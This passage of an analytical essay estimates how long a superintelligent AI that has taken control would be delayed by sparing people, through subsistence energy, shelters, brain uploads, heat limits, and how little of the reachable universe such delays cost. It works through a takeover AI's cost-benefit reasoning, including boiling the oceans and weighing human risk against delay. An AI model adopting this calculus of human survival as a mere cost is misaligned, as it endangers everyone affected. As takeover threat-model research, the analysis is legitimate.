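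The AI could raise the heat limit by blocking some sunlight, since 1 percent less sunlight offsets about 1.2 petawatts of waste heat. Goldblatt and Watson reject reflective particles in the upper atmosphere as a defence against the brightening Sun because the particles would not last long enough. That matters less to an AI that needs them for only a few years. Offsetting 10 petawatts would require blocking about 8 percent of sunlight, which would reduce both harvests and the AI's solar power.

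Shelters need much less land than farms, but more energy, because food has to grow without sunlight. Growing crops under lamps might take 5 kilowatts per person. Producing food from bacteria that live on hydrogen, made with electricity, could take perhaps 1 kilowatt per person. At 50 square metres of floor per person, including space for food production, ten-storey buildings for everyone would cover an area the size of Switzerland.

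Those buildings would weigh as much as all the concrete the world now pours in about 14 years. An industry a hundred times larger could produce that in about seven weeks. Greenblatt has suggested that an AI could expand its industry at full speed until it could build shelters quickly, then pause as needed while it moved people in. The AI would have to start before the surface became deadly, and the life support would have to work. After eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass habitat in Arizona, in 1991, the oxygen fell so low that the operators had to pump more in.

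Greenblatt also mentions an AI that boils the oceans while people live in a shelter. Sheltering people on Earth would then be extremely difficult. Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the pressure of a fully evaporated ocean at 270 bar, about the same as 2.7 kilometres underwater, at a temperature of at least 374 degrees. Moving the shelters into space would avoid this, but would take 82 million launches at a hundred passengers per rocket. An AI that wanted to boil the oceans and keep everyone biologically alive would need a much larger space industry first.

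Scans would remove nearly all of these limits. If a usable record of a brain took up one petabyte (a million gigabytes), the records of everyone alive would fit in about 40 tonnes of DNA. Nobody knows whether a petabyte is enough, or what a scan must capture to preserve a person's memories and character. An AI short of time could preserve the brains first and scan them later. The brains would weigh about 11 million tonnes in total and fit into a cube about 230 metres on a side. Running the scans would take about 0.2 terawatts if computers were as efficient as living brains, and more if they were less efficient.

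People disagree about whether anyone would survive this. Those who think survival consists in the continuation of memories and character can regard a faithful running copy as the same person, though a scan that is never run would give them little comfort. Others think survival requires the living body, and they will say that the AI killed the original and made a replica.

Greenblatt counts uploading as death only if the person doesn't consent and would object on reflection. One problem is that an AI could leave people to choose between uploading, a miserable shelter and death, and agreeing to upload would then hardly be free consent. Soares is stricter and counts it as death if an AI consumes people's bodies, whatever afterlife follows. An AI with only a slight wish to preserve people might not care whether uploading counts as death, and would then have little reason to provide shelters or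 keep Earth livable.

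## How long would that restraint delay the expansion?

An AI whose industry doubled every year would lose about four months by leaving people enough energy to subsist on. If protecting them also slowed its growth by 10 percent until it reached the limit of what Earth could support, it would lose another eleven months. If its industry doubled every two weeks instead, the two delays would total about 18 days. The delay could last decades, but mainly if industry in space grew slowly or kept needing parts from Earth.

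Most of these delays scale with the doubling time, T. A year roughly matches today's production methods, two weeks is near the physical limit for solar power, and a month lies in between. One reader of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimated about five weeks for machines a fifth of the normal size, since most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales (ovens and electric motors are exceptions).

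### Giving up part of the starting base

An industrial base of size A has size A × 2^(t/T) after a time t. If the AI hands a fraction f of the base to people at the start, it keeps (1 − f) × A and has to make up a factor of 1/(1 − f) before it is back where it began. The delay D is the time that takes:

D = T × log₂(1/(1 − f))

Here log₂ of a factor is the number of doublings needed to reach it. Giving up 10 percent delays the expansion by 0.15 doubling times, giving up half delays it by one, and giving up 99 percent delays it by 6.6. The formula doesn't include the AI's target size, so the delay is the same whether the target is a thousand power stations or the whole output of the Sun.

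People need food and energy every year, though, not just once. Suppose the AI controls power P and reserves a fixed amount u for people. Only the remainder, P − u, builds new industry, so it grows at the full rate from a smaller start. A permanent allowance therefore delays the expansion as much as a single gift of the fraction u/P on the first day. At subsistence, eight billion people need about 4 of the 18 terawatts (TW) the AI would start with. Reserving that 22 percent delays the expansion by 0.36 doublings, which is 4.4 months if the doubling time T is a year and five days if T is two weeks.

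Energy is the right thing to measure here because power supply is the slowest sector to expand in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives payback times for single sectors, or how long each takes to produce everything needed to replace its own equipment. The payback time is about a month for machine tools and nearly 19 months for electricity from present-day solar plants. An AI could therefore leave people a great deal of farmland, and even many of their workshops, with little delay to its expansion, but leaving them power stations would delay it more.

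The same allowance causes much less delay later on. Shelters with crops growing under lamps might need 40 TW, more than twice what the AI has at the start, so it couldn't supply them on the first day. Once it had 3 petawatts (PW), 40 TW would be just over 1 percent of its power and would set it back by a week if its power doubled every year.

The formula also covers an AI that sends off one 100-tonne seed with 2 megawatts of solar panels and then leaves Earth entirely alone. It keeps only a nine-millionth of the 18 TW, which delays its expansion by 23 doublings. This is an upper bound, because an AI that took everything still couldn't ship 18 TW of industry into space at once. If industry doubles every two weeks in space as well as on Earth, the delay is less than a year.

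### Slower growth

Rules that slow growth work differently, because the AI pays for them again with every doubling. If restraint lowers the growth rate by a fraction s, each doubling takes T/(1 − s) instead of T, and over n doublings the delay is

D = n × T × s/(1 − s)

Growing from 18 TW to 6 PW, the power that solar film on all the land could supply, takes 8.4 doublings. If restraint lowered the growth rate by 10 percent, the delay would be 0.93 doubling times at the original rate. Growing to the Sun's full output takes 44 doublings, and the same reduction would delay that by 4.9 doubling times. The smaller delay is usually the relevant one, because a rule against polluting Earth's rivers need not slow a factory on Mercury.

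The number of doublings depends on what the AI is trying to increase. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on energy captured at Earth, and by another factor of a billion on the Sun's full output. The 100,000-fold increase is nearly 17 doublings, twice as many as for power, so an AI that cared mostly about computing would lose 1.8 doublings during that increase from the same slowdown.

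Giving up fossil fuels is a realistic example, and with today's technology it would slow growth considerably. In Part 4, Binder puts the maximum growth rate at 1.15 a year for an economy that uses present energy sources and has no offices or other facilities for workers. If that economy runs on electricity from today's solar plants, the rate is 0.48. Doubling then takes 17 months instead of 7, so the AI is delayed by ten months for each doubling it could have fuelled with oil, gas or coal.

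The number of such doublings depends on the fuel. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, oil would last for about two doublings, and going without fossil fuels for two doublings would delay the expansion by about 20 months. One reader pointed out that factories can turn coal into liquid fuel. Companies already do this commercially, though on a small scale compared with what an AI would need. Known reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon, enough for nearly seven doublings at the faster rate. Leaving all those reserves unused would delay the expansion by almost six years.

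That loss disappears if the AI can make the thin solar film. Binder finds that solar, nuclear and fossil power all have energy payback times of days to weeks near the physical limits. Restraint slows growth only where the polluting method is also faster, and an AI with that film would have little reason to burn coal, whether or not it cared about the climate.

Some restraints delay a fast-growing industry nearly as long as a slower one. Suppose that protecting people adds a month to the construction of every new plant, perhaps because the AI has to clear a site safely or fit filters. The equation for the Mercury plan applies here: g = r × e^(−gL), where g is the growth rate, L is the lag and r is the growth rate without a lag. With r at 0.79 a year, lengthening the lag from three months to four delays the climb to 6 PW by about five months. If industry instead starts with no lag and doubles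 every two weeks, adding a month makes each doubling take 29 days and delays the climb by about four months. For a very fast industry, the main delay from sparing people may therefore come from waiting for things that don't speed up with industry, such as harvests and evacuations.

### A lower ceiling on Earth

A limit on waste heat would not slow growth at first, but it would stop it early. Balbi and Lingam study planets where energy use, and with it waste heat, grows exponentially. Such growth reaches the heat limit after a fixed number of doublings. If the AI accepts at most another 1.5 degrees of warming, it can run about 1 PW of machinery on a favourable mix of solar sites, or 0.3 PW on nuclear fission. Starting from 18 TW, it would reach the limit after about six doublings on solar power or four on fission.

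Growth that can't happen on Earth has to happen somewhere else. Suppose the AI moves into space when it reaches its ceiling, and that the size of what it sends is proportional to the size of its industry at that point. Let C be the ceiling without restraint and C′ the lower one. The AI that holds back sends a smaller package, but it reaches its ceiling sooner and so leaves sooner. Its delay is

D = (Tₛ − T) × log₂(C/C′)

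where Tₛ is the doubling time in space. If industry doubles as fast in space as on Earth, the lower ceiling costs nothing, because the AI simply does its next few doublings elsewhere. If doubling takes one year on Earth and two in space, cutting the ceiling from 6 PW to 1 PW costs 2.6 years. If space is the faster place to grow, the AI would have left before reaching either ceiling.

The advantage of leaving early disappears if the AI has to wait for a working seed. Suppose it takes ten years to develop one, by which time industry on Earth has stopped growing with or without restraint. The AI then leaves on the same day in both cases, but with a smaller package if it held back, so the delay is the full Tₛ × log₂(C/C′).

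Waiting for the seed, however, reduces the delays from other forms of restraint. With a yearly doubling time, an unrestrained AI reaches 6 PW after 8.4 years. If it gives away half its base at the start, it gets there after 9.4 years, still before the seed is ready, so the gift doesn't delay the expansion. Nor does a growth rate 10 percent lower. This assumes that more factories and computers wouldn't speed up the research, though they probably would to some extent.

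The ceiling would be almost irrelevant if AIs left Earth as soon as some forecasts suggest. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, expects that a year or two after AIs take over research, they will probably have technologies such as spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. If industry doubled every year, it would by then have reached only about 72 TW, well below even the fission limit.

A lower ceiling would rarely leave the AI with too little energy to launch a seed. Lifting a million tonnes out of Earth's gravity takes at least 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much energy as people now use in an hour. Even if the launches wasted 99 percent of their energy, they would need only four days of today's supply. Rockets and the design of the seed are much more likely to delay the launch.

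The table compares kinds of restraint. In the rows for a lower ceiling, industry doubles at the same speed in space as on Earth.

| Restraint | Doublings lost | T = 1 year | T = 1 month | T = 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up 10 percent of the starting base | 0.15 | 8 weeks | 5 days | 2 days |
| Reserve 4 of 18 TW for people | 0.36 | 4.4 months | 11 days | 5 days |
| Give up half | 1 | 1 year | 1 month | 2 weeks |
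| Give up 99 percent | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 3 months |
| Give up all but a 100-tonne seed | 23 | 23 years | 23 months | 11 months |
| Grow 10 percent slower up to 6 PW | 0.93 | 11 months | 4 weeks | 13 days |
| Grow 10 percent slower up to the Sun's full output | 4.9 | 4.9 years | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| Stop at 1 PW instead of 6, leaving Earth at once | 0 | none | none | none |
| Stop at 1 PW instead of 6, leaving on a fixed later date | 2.6 | 2.6 years | 11 weeks | 5 weeks |

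### What compounding does to an early sacrifice

People who think restraint would sacrifice a lot often argue that early resources matter more than later ones because they compound. *The Astronomical Sacrifice Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument even to a superintelligence that wants to create as much human value as it can. On this view, even a benevolent AI has a reason to neglect the people living on Earth early in its expansion, because energy goes to waste throughout the universe every second and any resources used to help them leave less for building machines to capture it.

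If an AI with 18 TW leaves one kilowatt to a household on the first day, and its industry doubles every year, it will command the Sun's whole output about 2.5 thousandths of a second later than it otherwise would. By then, the kilowatt would have doubled 44 times to 21 PW, more than three times what solar film could generate on all of Earth's land. The delay is still that short because industry about to reach the Sun's full output grows by 21 PW in 2.5 thousandths of a second.

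The absolute gap grows, but the proportional gap stays at 10 percent. An AI that gives up 10 percent of 18 TW is 1.8 TW behind on the first day and 600 TW behind when its unrestrained counterpart reaches 6 PW. If 6 PW is the most anyone can reach on Earth, the restrained AI gets there eight weeks later and the gap closes. It permanently loses some output during the climb, and everything that comes afterwards is delayed by eight weeks.

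The intuition that an early delay causes ever-larger losses probably comes from savings accounts, which can grow without limit. Someone who starts saving a year late falls further behind every year. But an industry on a planet or around a star eventually runs out of room to grow, so the gap left by a late start can't keep widening.

Compounding is a better argument against slower growth, because the proportional gap then widens along with the absolute one. An AI that grows 10 percent more slowly has a twentieth as much industry as an unrestrained AI when the unrestrained one reaches the Sun's full output. The slower AI still reaches that level, 4.9 of the faster AI's doubling times later. But if a rival were growing at the full rate throughout, the twentyfold gap could well decide which of them ended up with the solar system.

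The doubling time will probably change during the expansion, so the delay from giving away half the industrial base early on depends on why growth speeds up. If it speeds up because industry gets larger and gains experience, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the AI has to repeat a stretch of growth at the slow initial pace. On Binder's estimate for converting the existing economy, that could take four years or more. If growth speeds up because research delivers better machines on a schedule that doesn't depend on the amount of industry, an AI with half as much industry gets those machines on the same date. Once industry doubles every two weeks, that AI is two weeks behind. A superintelligence would presumably improve its machines in both ways, so the delay lies between two weeks and several years.

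### Testing Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates

Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, but he wrote that the answer depends a lot on how the transition to advanced AI unfolds. He put the delay at hours or days under the views he associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though he finds those views implausible.

In a reply to a reader of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt repeated the notes' estimate that moving everyone into shelters would delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably less than a month, at least if AI progress is fast. He said that sparing Earth from destruction and doing more of the growth in space would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one.

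None of these estimates includes a doubling time, but the formulas can be worked backwards from each delay to the amount of restraint that would cause it.

| Doubling time | Share of the starting base a month's delay buys | Slowdown up to 6 PW a month's delay buys | Share of the starting base a year's delay buys | Slowdown up to 6 PW a year's delay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 percent | 1 percent | 50 percent | 11 percent |
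| 1 month | 50 percent | 11 percent | 99.98 percent | 59 percent |
| 2 weeks | 78 percent | 21 percent | almost everything | 76 percent |

Christiano's guess looks right if industry doubles every month or faster. A month's delay would then be enough to provide subsistence twice over, or to let industry grow about a tenth more slowly. If industry doubles every year, the guess is too low. Subsistence alone would delay the expansion by 4.4 months, which is still nearer a month than a year, but an AI that also had to switch early from fossil fuels to today's solar plants would lose well over a year.

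The delay would shrink to hours only if industry doubled in about a day. Forethought thinks physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, so a one-day doubling is about as fast as anyone has proposed. At that rate, reserving 22 percent of the starting base would delay the expansion by about nine hours. But nobody could move eight billion people into shelters in nine hours, so the AI would have to keep the surface livable until it no longer needed Earth. That would take about a month, the time a 100-tonne seed doubling every day would need to match Earth's ceiling.

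Greenblatt's estimate for shelters depends on when the AI builds them. To pour 14 years' worth of concrete at the present rate in a month, industry would have to grow 168-fold. It would reach that size after about seven doublings, when it would be using roughly 3 PW. Moving people looks manageable, since about 550,000 buses could move everyone in a month if each carried 50 people and made ten trips a day, and most people could have a shelter near home.

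Keeping everyone alive until the shelters are ready is difficult. With fission, 3 PW of electricity produces about 9 PW of heat, close to the level that would start a runaway greenhouse effect and boil off the oceans. With solar film the heat is tolerable, but the film covers half the world's land, and the AI has to leave farmland uncovered. It also has to leave people their 4 TW from the first day, which alone delays the expansion by more than a month unless industry doubles in under three months. "Full speed until the shelters are ready" therefore already includes several years of restraint if T is a year. Greenblatt's argument depends mostly on its own condition that progress is fast.

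If the AI did all of its 8.4 doublings in space instead of on Earth, the delay would be 8.4 times the extra time each doubling took. The delay would stay under three years if each doubling took no more than about four months longer in space, and under one year if it took at most six weeks longer. If the AI grew on Earth up to 1 PW and only then moved to space, each doubling there could take up to 14 months longer for a three-year delay. Nobody has run a factory off Earth, so there is no evidence yet on whether the real difference falls within these limits.

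Earth is a poor source of material for a Dyson swarm, although the reader Greenblatt was answering suspected that starting from the Moon and Mercury instead might cause a large delay. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes seven times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury. Earth is valuable for the machinery already on it, and the AI can use much of that without taking the planet apart.

Greenblatt's estimates for brain scans are hard to reconcile. According to the notes, keeping people only as uploads might cost a thousandth as much as preserving Earth. If the cost comes almost entirely from delay, as he argues, and preserving Earth takes a month, uploading everyone would delay the AI by only 44 minutes. That could be true if the scanning happened while industry grew. But in the discussion, he said that rounding up and scanning people seemed to cause about as much delay as sheltering them.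 The second view is more plausible, since both plans require the AI to reach every person on Earth before the surface becomes deadly.

### How the delay could reach decades

Slow doubling is the simplest way to get a long delay. Using today's methods, solar power and realistic construction lags, industry on Earth might double every 22 months. If restraint then halved its growth rate, reaching 6 PW would take about 31 years instead of 15. Conditions like these suit an AI that has taken over the world without being much better at engineering than people are. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* makes the underlying point that the time to reach any ceiling is inversely proportional to the growth rate. (It also suggests that raising the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year would turn timelines of several thousand years into decades, but on its own rule they would shrink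 only fivefold, to centuries.)

A strict heat limit delays the expansion more if the AI also leaves Earth late. Suppose the AI relies on fission, so that it has to stop at 0.3 PW instead of 6 PW, and takes so long to develop a seed that industry on Earth stops growing well before the AI leaves. The AI is then 4.3 doublings behind, which is a delay of a little over four years if industry in space doubles every year, or 22 years if it doubles every five.

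The worst case is an industry in space that can never make all its own parts. At 20 kilowatts per tonne of equipment, the figure behind the 100-tonne seed, the AI would need 300 billion tonnes of equipment to match 6 PW in space. If a fifth of that came from Earth, it would have to launch 60 billion tonnes. Suppose it uses a tenth of its power for launches, and each launch takes ten times the minimum energy. The launches would then take two years at 6 PW, 12 years at 1 PW, and 40 years at 0.3 PW, the heat limit for fission. That limit would therefore delay the AI by 38 years. If only 1 percent of the equipment came from Earth, the delay would be less than two years.

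An AI could avoid most of these problems by putting film on dark ground and at sea instead of building reactors, shading the planet for a few years, or working on the seed while its industry on Earth was still small. It would have good reason to try, because the same conditions also slow an AI that spares nobody. If industry in space doubles every five years, going from 6 PW to the Sun's full output takes about 180 years even without restraint, and the 22 years lost to the heat limit add about an eighth to that.

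## How much of the reachable universe would a short delay lose?

An AI that began expanding a year late would lose about one part in 5.5 billion of everything it could ever reach, or about three galaxies by one count and fewer than one by another. A month's delay would lose one part in 66 billion. If growth in space went badly, the delay could be several decades, but even that would lose less than one part in 100 million.

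### Why there is a limit

Space is expanding and carrying distant galaxies away from each other, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. The expansion has been speeding up for about six billion years. Physicists attribute this to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills empty space. If its density stays constant, the distances between far-apart galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates which galaxies a spreading civilisation could still reach and how quickly galaxies pass out of its reach.

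The calculation is easiest on a map that stretches along with space, so that galaxies stay at fixed points and all distances are present-day ones. A beam of light leaving Earth now crosses one light year of this map in its first year. Once space has doubled in size, a year of travel covers only half a light year on the map, and after another doubling only a quarter. These shrinking steps add up to a finite distance,

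r = ∫ c dt / a(t)

where c is the speed of light, a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with today, and the sum runs from now into the endless future. It comes to 16.5 billion light years. As a rough check, if space were already doubling every 12 billion years, the total would be 12 billion divided by 0.69, or about 17.3 billion. The real figure is slightly lower because space is still expanding a little faster than that.

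Nothing that leaves Earth today can reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light years away. The sphere inside that boundary holds less than 5 percent of the galaxies in the observable universe, which extends to 46.4 billion light years because the light we see from its edge set out when everything was much closer together. Ord points out that a probe could eventually reach some of the galaxies between 14.4 and 16.5 billion light years away, even though they are receding faster than light, because the expansion also increases the probe's own distance from Earth.

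### The yearly loss

Light that leaves a year late misses the first step of the journey, which is one light year on the map. The boundary therefore closes in by one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so a small percentage fall in the radius causes three times that percentage fall in volume:

yearly loss = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

A one-year delay would lose about 2 parts in 10 billion of the reachable universe, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. Pablo and Leo, in an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reach a similar figure from the universe's age alone. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so one wouldn't expect its processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value in a year. The actual loss is nearly twice that, which is close for such a crude argument.

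| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost, of 17.5 billion | Galaxies lost, of 4.13 billion | Present light of what is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 2 trillion | 0.01 | 0.002 | 50 million Suns |
| 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion | 0.3 | 0.07 | 1.5 billion Suns |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3 | 0.8 | 18 billion Suns |
| 10 years | 1 part in 550 million | 30 | 8 | 180 billion Suns |
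| 1,000 years | 1 part in 5.5 million | 3,000 | 800 | 18 trillion Suns |

The loss stays proportional to the delay for a very long time. Ord puts it at 0.02 percent after a million years, 2 percent after 100 million and about 20 percent after a billion. After about 150 billion years, everything outside the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way, would be permanently out of reach.

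Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that galaxies become unreachable while an AI waits. But the galaxies lost to a year's delay are the ones it would have reached last. They lie in a shell one light year thick at the edge of the reachable universe, and even light that left on time would take more than 400 billion years to get there. By then, all the Sun-like stars that exist today will have burned out. The smallest red dwarfs will still be shining and the matter will still be there, so these galaxies would have some value, but little for an AI that wanted starlight soon.

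### Counting galaxies

Ord's estimate of the number of reachable galaxies differs from Armstrong and Sandberg's by a factor of four, and two causes contribute about equally to the difference.

Ord's estimate of the number of reachable galaxies differs from Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because they assume different distances. Ord uses 16.5 billion light years, which is the limit for light. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, losing speed as space expands. A coasting probe launched at 99 percent of the speed of light reaches only 13.3 billion light years, which cuts the volume almost in half. The estimates also differ in which galaxies they include. Ord uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light years on a side, which gives 17.5 billion reachable galaxies (he rounds this to 20 billion, since nobody knows the number precisely). Armstrong and Sandberg include only "bright"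 galaxies, and find fewer than half as many in the same volume.

The probes' speed affects the total number of galaxies they can reach much more than the share lost through delay. The first three rows below use Armstrong and Sandberg's distances and galaxy counts. The last column comes from repeating their calculation for probes that leave a year later.

| Launch speed | Farthest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies in reach | Share lost per year of delay | One galaxy lost every |
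|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of light, coasting | 4.0 | 116 million | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 48 years |
| 80 percent of light, coasting | 7.6 | 762 million | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 years |
| 99 percent of light, coasting | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15 months |
| Speed of light | 16.5 | 17.5 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 months |

A slower probe can reach a smaller sphere, but that sphere also shrinks more slowly, so a delay loses about the same proportion of it. Ord finds the same for probes that maintain a constant speed by stopping to refuel, at 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light. A probe slower than about 0.2 percent of the speed of light couldn't escape the Milky Way, so an AI limited to such speeds would lose no other galaxies by waiting.

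Ord writes that a year's delay would be worth it if the AI could use the time to make its probes faster by one part in 5 billion. In fact, a third of that improvement would be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. Going from 80 to 99 percent of the speed of light puts more than three billion additional galaxies within an AI's reach. A delay would have to last several billion years to lose as large a share.

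Galaxies are a poor unit for measuring the loss, because most are small. Ord estimates that all the stars in the reachable universe together give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, a hundred billion billion times as much as the Sun. That averages about six billion Suns for each of its 17.5 billion galaxies, while the Milky Way gives off as much light as about a hundred billion Suns. The three galaxies lost in a year therefore amount to about a fifth of the Milky Way, which itself gives off about a billionth of the reachable universe's light.

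### Christiano's and Greenblatt's fractions

Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. At the yearly loss worked out above, that range corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years. His guess for the delay itself was closer to a month than a year. A one-month delay would lose about 15 trillionths, which is near the middle of his range on a logarithmic scale, so his two guesses are consistent with each other and with the cosmology.

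Greenblatt estimates in the Redwood Research notes that a short delay would lose well under a billionth of the reachable universe, which is right for the delays he had in mind. A month's delay would lose a seventieth of a billionth, and a year's delay would lose less than a fifth of a billionth.

The estimate fails for delays longer than five and a half years. If industry doubled only once a year and the AI left Earth alone after launching a single 100-tonne seed, the AI would be up to 23 years late and lose about 4 billionths of the reachable universe. If industry in space always needed a fifth of its parts from Earth, the delay could be 38 years, which would lose 7 billionths, or some 120 galaxies by Ord's count. These shares are still tiny, but they are hundreds of times larger than the loss from a one-month delay.

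### Starlight that burns unused

A delay also wastes energy in the galaxies an AI does reach, because their stars keep shining with nobody to collect the light. The stars in the reachable universe give off 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or about 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules a year. Ord estimates that less than 0.001 percent of all matter will ever become starlight, or at most about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules. A year of starlight at the present rate is about 4 parts in 100 billion of that total, a quarter of the loss from the closing boundary.

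That is too low for distant galaxies, because the gap between two probes that leave a year apart grows as space expands. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light would need about 30 billion years to reach half the galaxies within range. By then space will be six times as large as it is now, so the later probe would arrive six years behind. But the stars will also have faded by then, so each year of delay would lose less starlight. The two kinds of loss also overlap, because the galaxies at the very edge will have lost most of their light before anything reaches them. A fair estimate for an AI that lives on starlight is a total loss of 2 to 4 parts in 10 billion for each year of delay.

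An AI with better engineering would lose less. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light over their lives. Matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light, over fifty times as much. If an AI could take stars apart and feed them to black holes, the starlight it missed beforehand would hardly matter, as Ord observes, though the engineering would be formidable. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible might also store its fuel for hundreds of billions of years before using it, because the universe is cooling and erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures.

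An AI that never left the solar system would lose only sunlight by delaying. The Sun has about five billion years left in its present state, so a year without a Dyson swarm would waste about one part in 5 billion of the remaining sunlight. By coincidence, an AI that planned to expand to other galaxies would lose almost exactly the same fraction of the reachable universe for each year of delay.

### Bostrom's argument about waste and safety

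The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known argument about such delays, with a human civilisation in mind. It begins with suns that heat "empty rooms", using up energy that future people could have lived on. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, which has about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ human minds at once, so every century of delay loses that many lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Even with no simulated people and only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

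Bostrom rejects this apparent case for haste because galaxies last for billions of years, while people could only change the date of colonisation by years or decades. If there is any chance that a civilisation destroys itself first, reducing that chance matters far more. He estimates that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The case for patience is stronger still because the reachable universe shrinks so slowly. At 1.8 parts in 10 billion a year, losing 1 percent of it would take 55 million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also concludes that the relative loss is what matters and that it gives humanity no reason to rush.

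An absolute number such as 10²⁹ lives lost per second isn't enough to decide whether a delay is worth accepting, because what the delay protects is just as enormous. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, while a one-in-a-billion chance of failure loses more than seventeen on average. A year's delay that removed that risk would therefore save more galaxies than it lost.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about what humanity might keep after AIs take control, applies similar reasoning to the decision to build such AIs. It takes the reachable universe to hold about four billion galaxies and argues that humanity could wait as long as 1,000 years before starting an intelligence explosion. That wait would lose 800 of those galaxies by the boundary calculation, or one in every 5.5 million, while handing the universe to a misaligned AI would lose nearly all of them.

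A misaligned AI could reason the same way about sparing Earth, and the result doesn't always favour people. A month spent testing its plans or making its probes more reliable would make up for the delay if it raised the chance of success by 15 parts in a trillion. The AI could also leave people alone during any such work. But if living people had one chance in a billion of eventually taking everything from it, that risk would be as bad for the AI as a delay of five and a half years. Christiano thinks a fairly advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to far below one in a billion, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is wrong, the danger from people could easily matter more to the AI than the time needed to protect them.

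### Delays that don't move every launch

All these figures assume that a delay at the start pushes back every later launch by the same amount. They also leave out other civilisations, which could claim distant galaxies first, in which case the same delay would lose more.

A delay on Earth need not hold up every probe. Only galaxies near the boundary of the reachable universe are urgent, and the great majority will remain in reach for hundreds of millions of years, so an AI could launch probes at the farthest targets first. With 40 of Armstrong and Sandberg's one-kilogram probes per target, reaching the 0.8 galaxies that become unreachable each year would take about 32 launches. An industry using 6 petawatts, the ceiling for solar power on Earth, could power those launches in under two hours, even if the launchers wasted half the energy. An AI that already had working probes could in principle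 spare Earth for years without losing any galaxies.

The AI would have trouble aiming at the galaxies about to pass out of reach, though. Cosmologists know the constants that set the boundary of the reachable universe to within about 1 percent, which leaves the boundary's position uncertain by more than 100 million light years. The shell lost in a year is one light year thick. Unless the AI could measure the expansion of space far more precisely, it would have to send probes toward tens of millions of galaxies to catch the right one, and it could never tell which galaxies a delay had put out of reach.

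### If dark energy is changing

The calculation assumes that dark energy keeps the same density forever, but recent evidence casts some doubt on that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 490 million light years apart. Astronomers can measure how large that separation looks at different distances to work out how fast space was expanding at different times. In March 2025, the DESI team reported that dark energy seems to be weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling she was "very convinced". The cosmologist George Efstathiou said he was more confident that the team's interpretation was wrong than those odds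 would suggest it was right.

The evidence since then is mixed. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), the signal appears only when astronomers combine DESI's map with other data, and it falls short of the usual standard for a discovery. The article adds that a more precise DESI result from July 2026 moved part of the evidence back toward constant dark energy. Space Daily's *For nearly three decades, standard cosmology has treated dark energy as a constant* (2026) reports that a new catalogue of 2,884 exploding stars strengthens the hint when combined with other measurements, but the statistical support is weak and the exploding stars alone show no change in dark energy. The final results of another large galaxy survey also don't quite fit the standard theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). None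 of this means that the expansion has stopped speeding up, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports evidence that it hasn't.

The pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, called w, determines how a change in dark energy would affect how much a delay would lose. Constant dark energy has w = −1. Measurements put w within about 10 percent of that, if it doesn't vary over time. The table shows the effect at either end of that range, with the boundary recalculated for each value.

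| Dark energy | Boundary (billion light years) | Share lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grows denser, w = −1.1 | 14.3 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Constant, w = −1 | 16.5 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Thins slowly, w = −0.9 | 19.4 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Too weak to speed up the expansion, w above −1/3 | none | none from expansion |

If dark energy is weakening, as DESI's results suggest, a delay would probably lose less than the standard figure. The boundary of the reachable universe would move outward, and if the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. An AI would still lose starlight by waiting, and, as Ord warns, most matter might have decayed by the time its probes reached the farthest galaxies.

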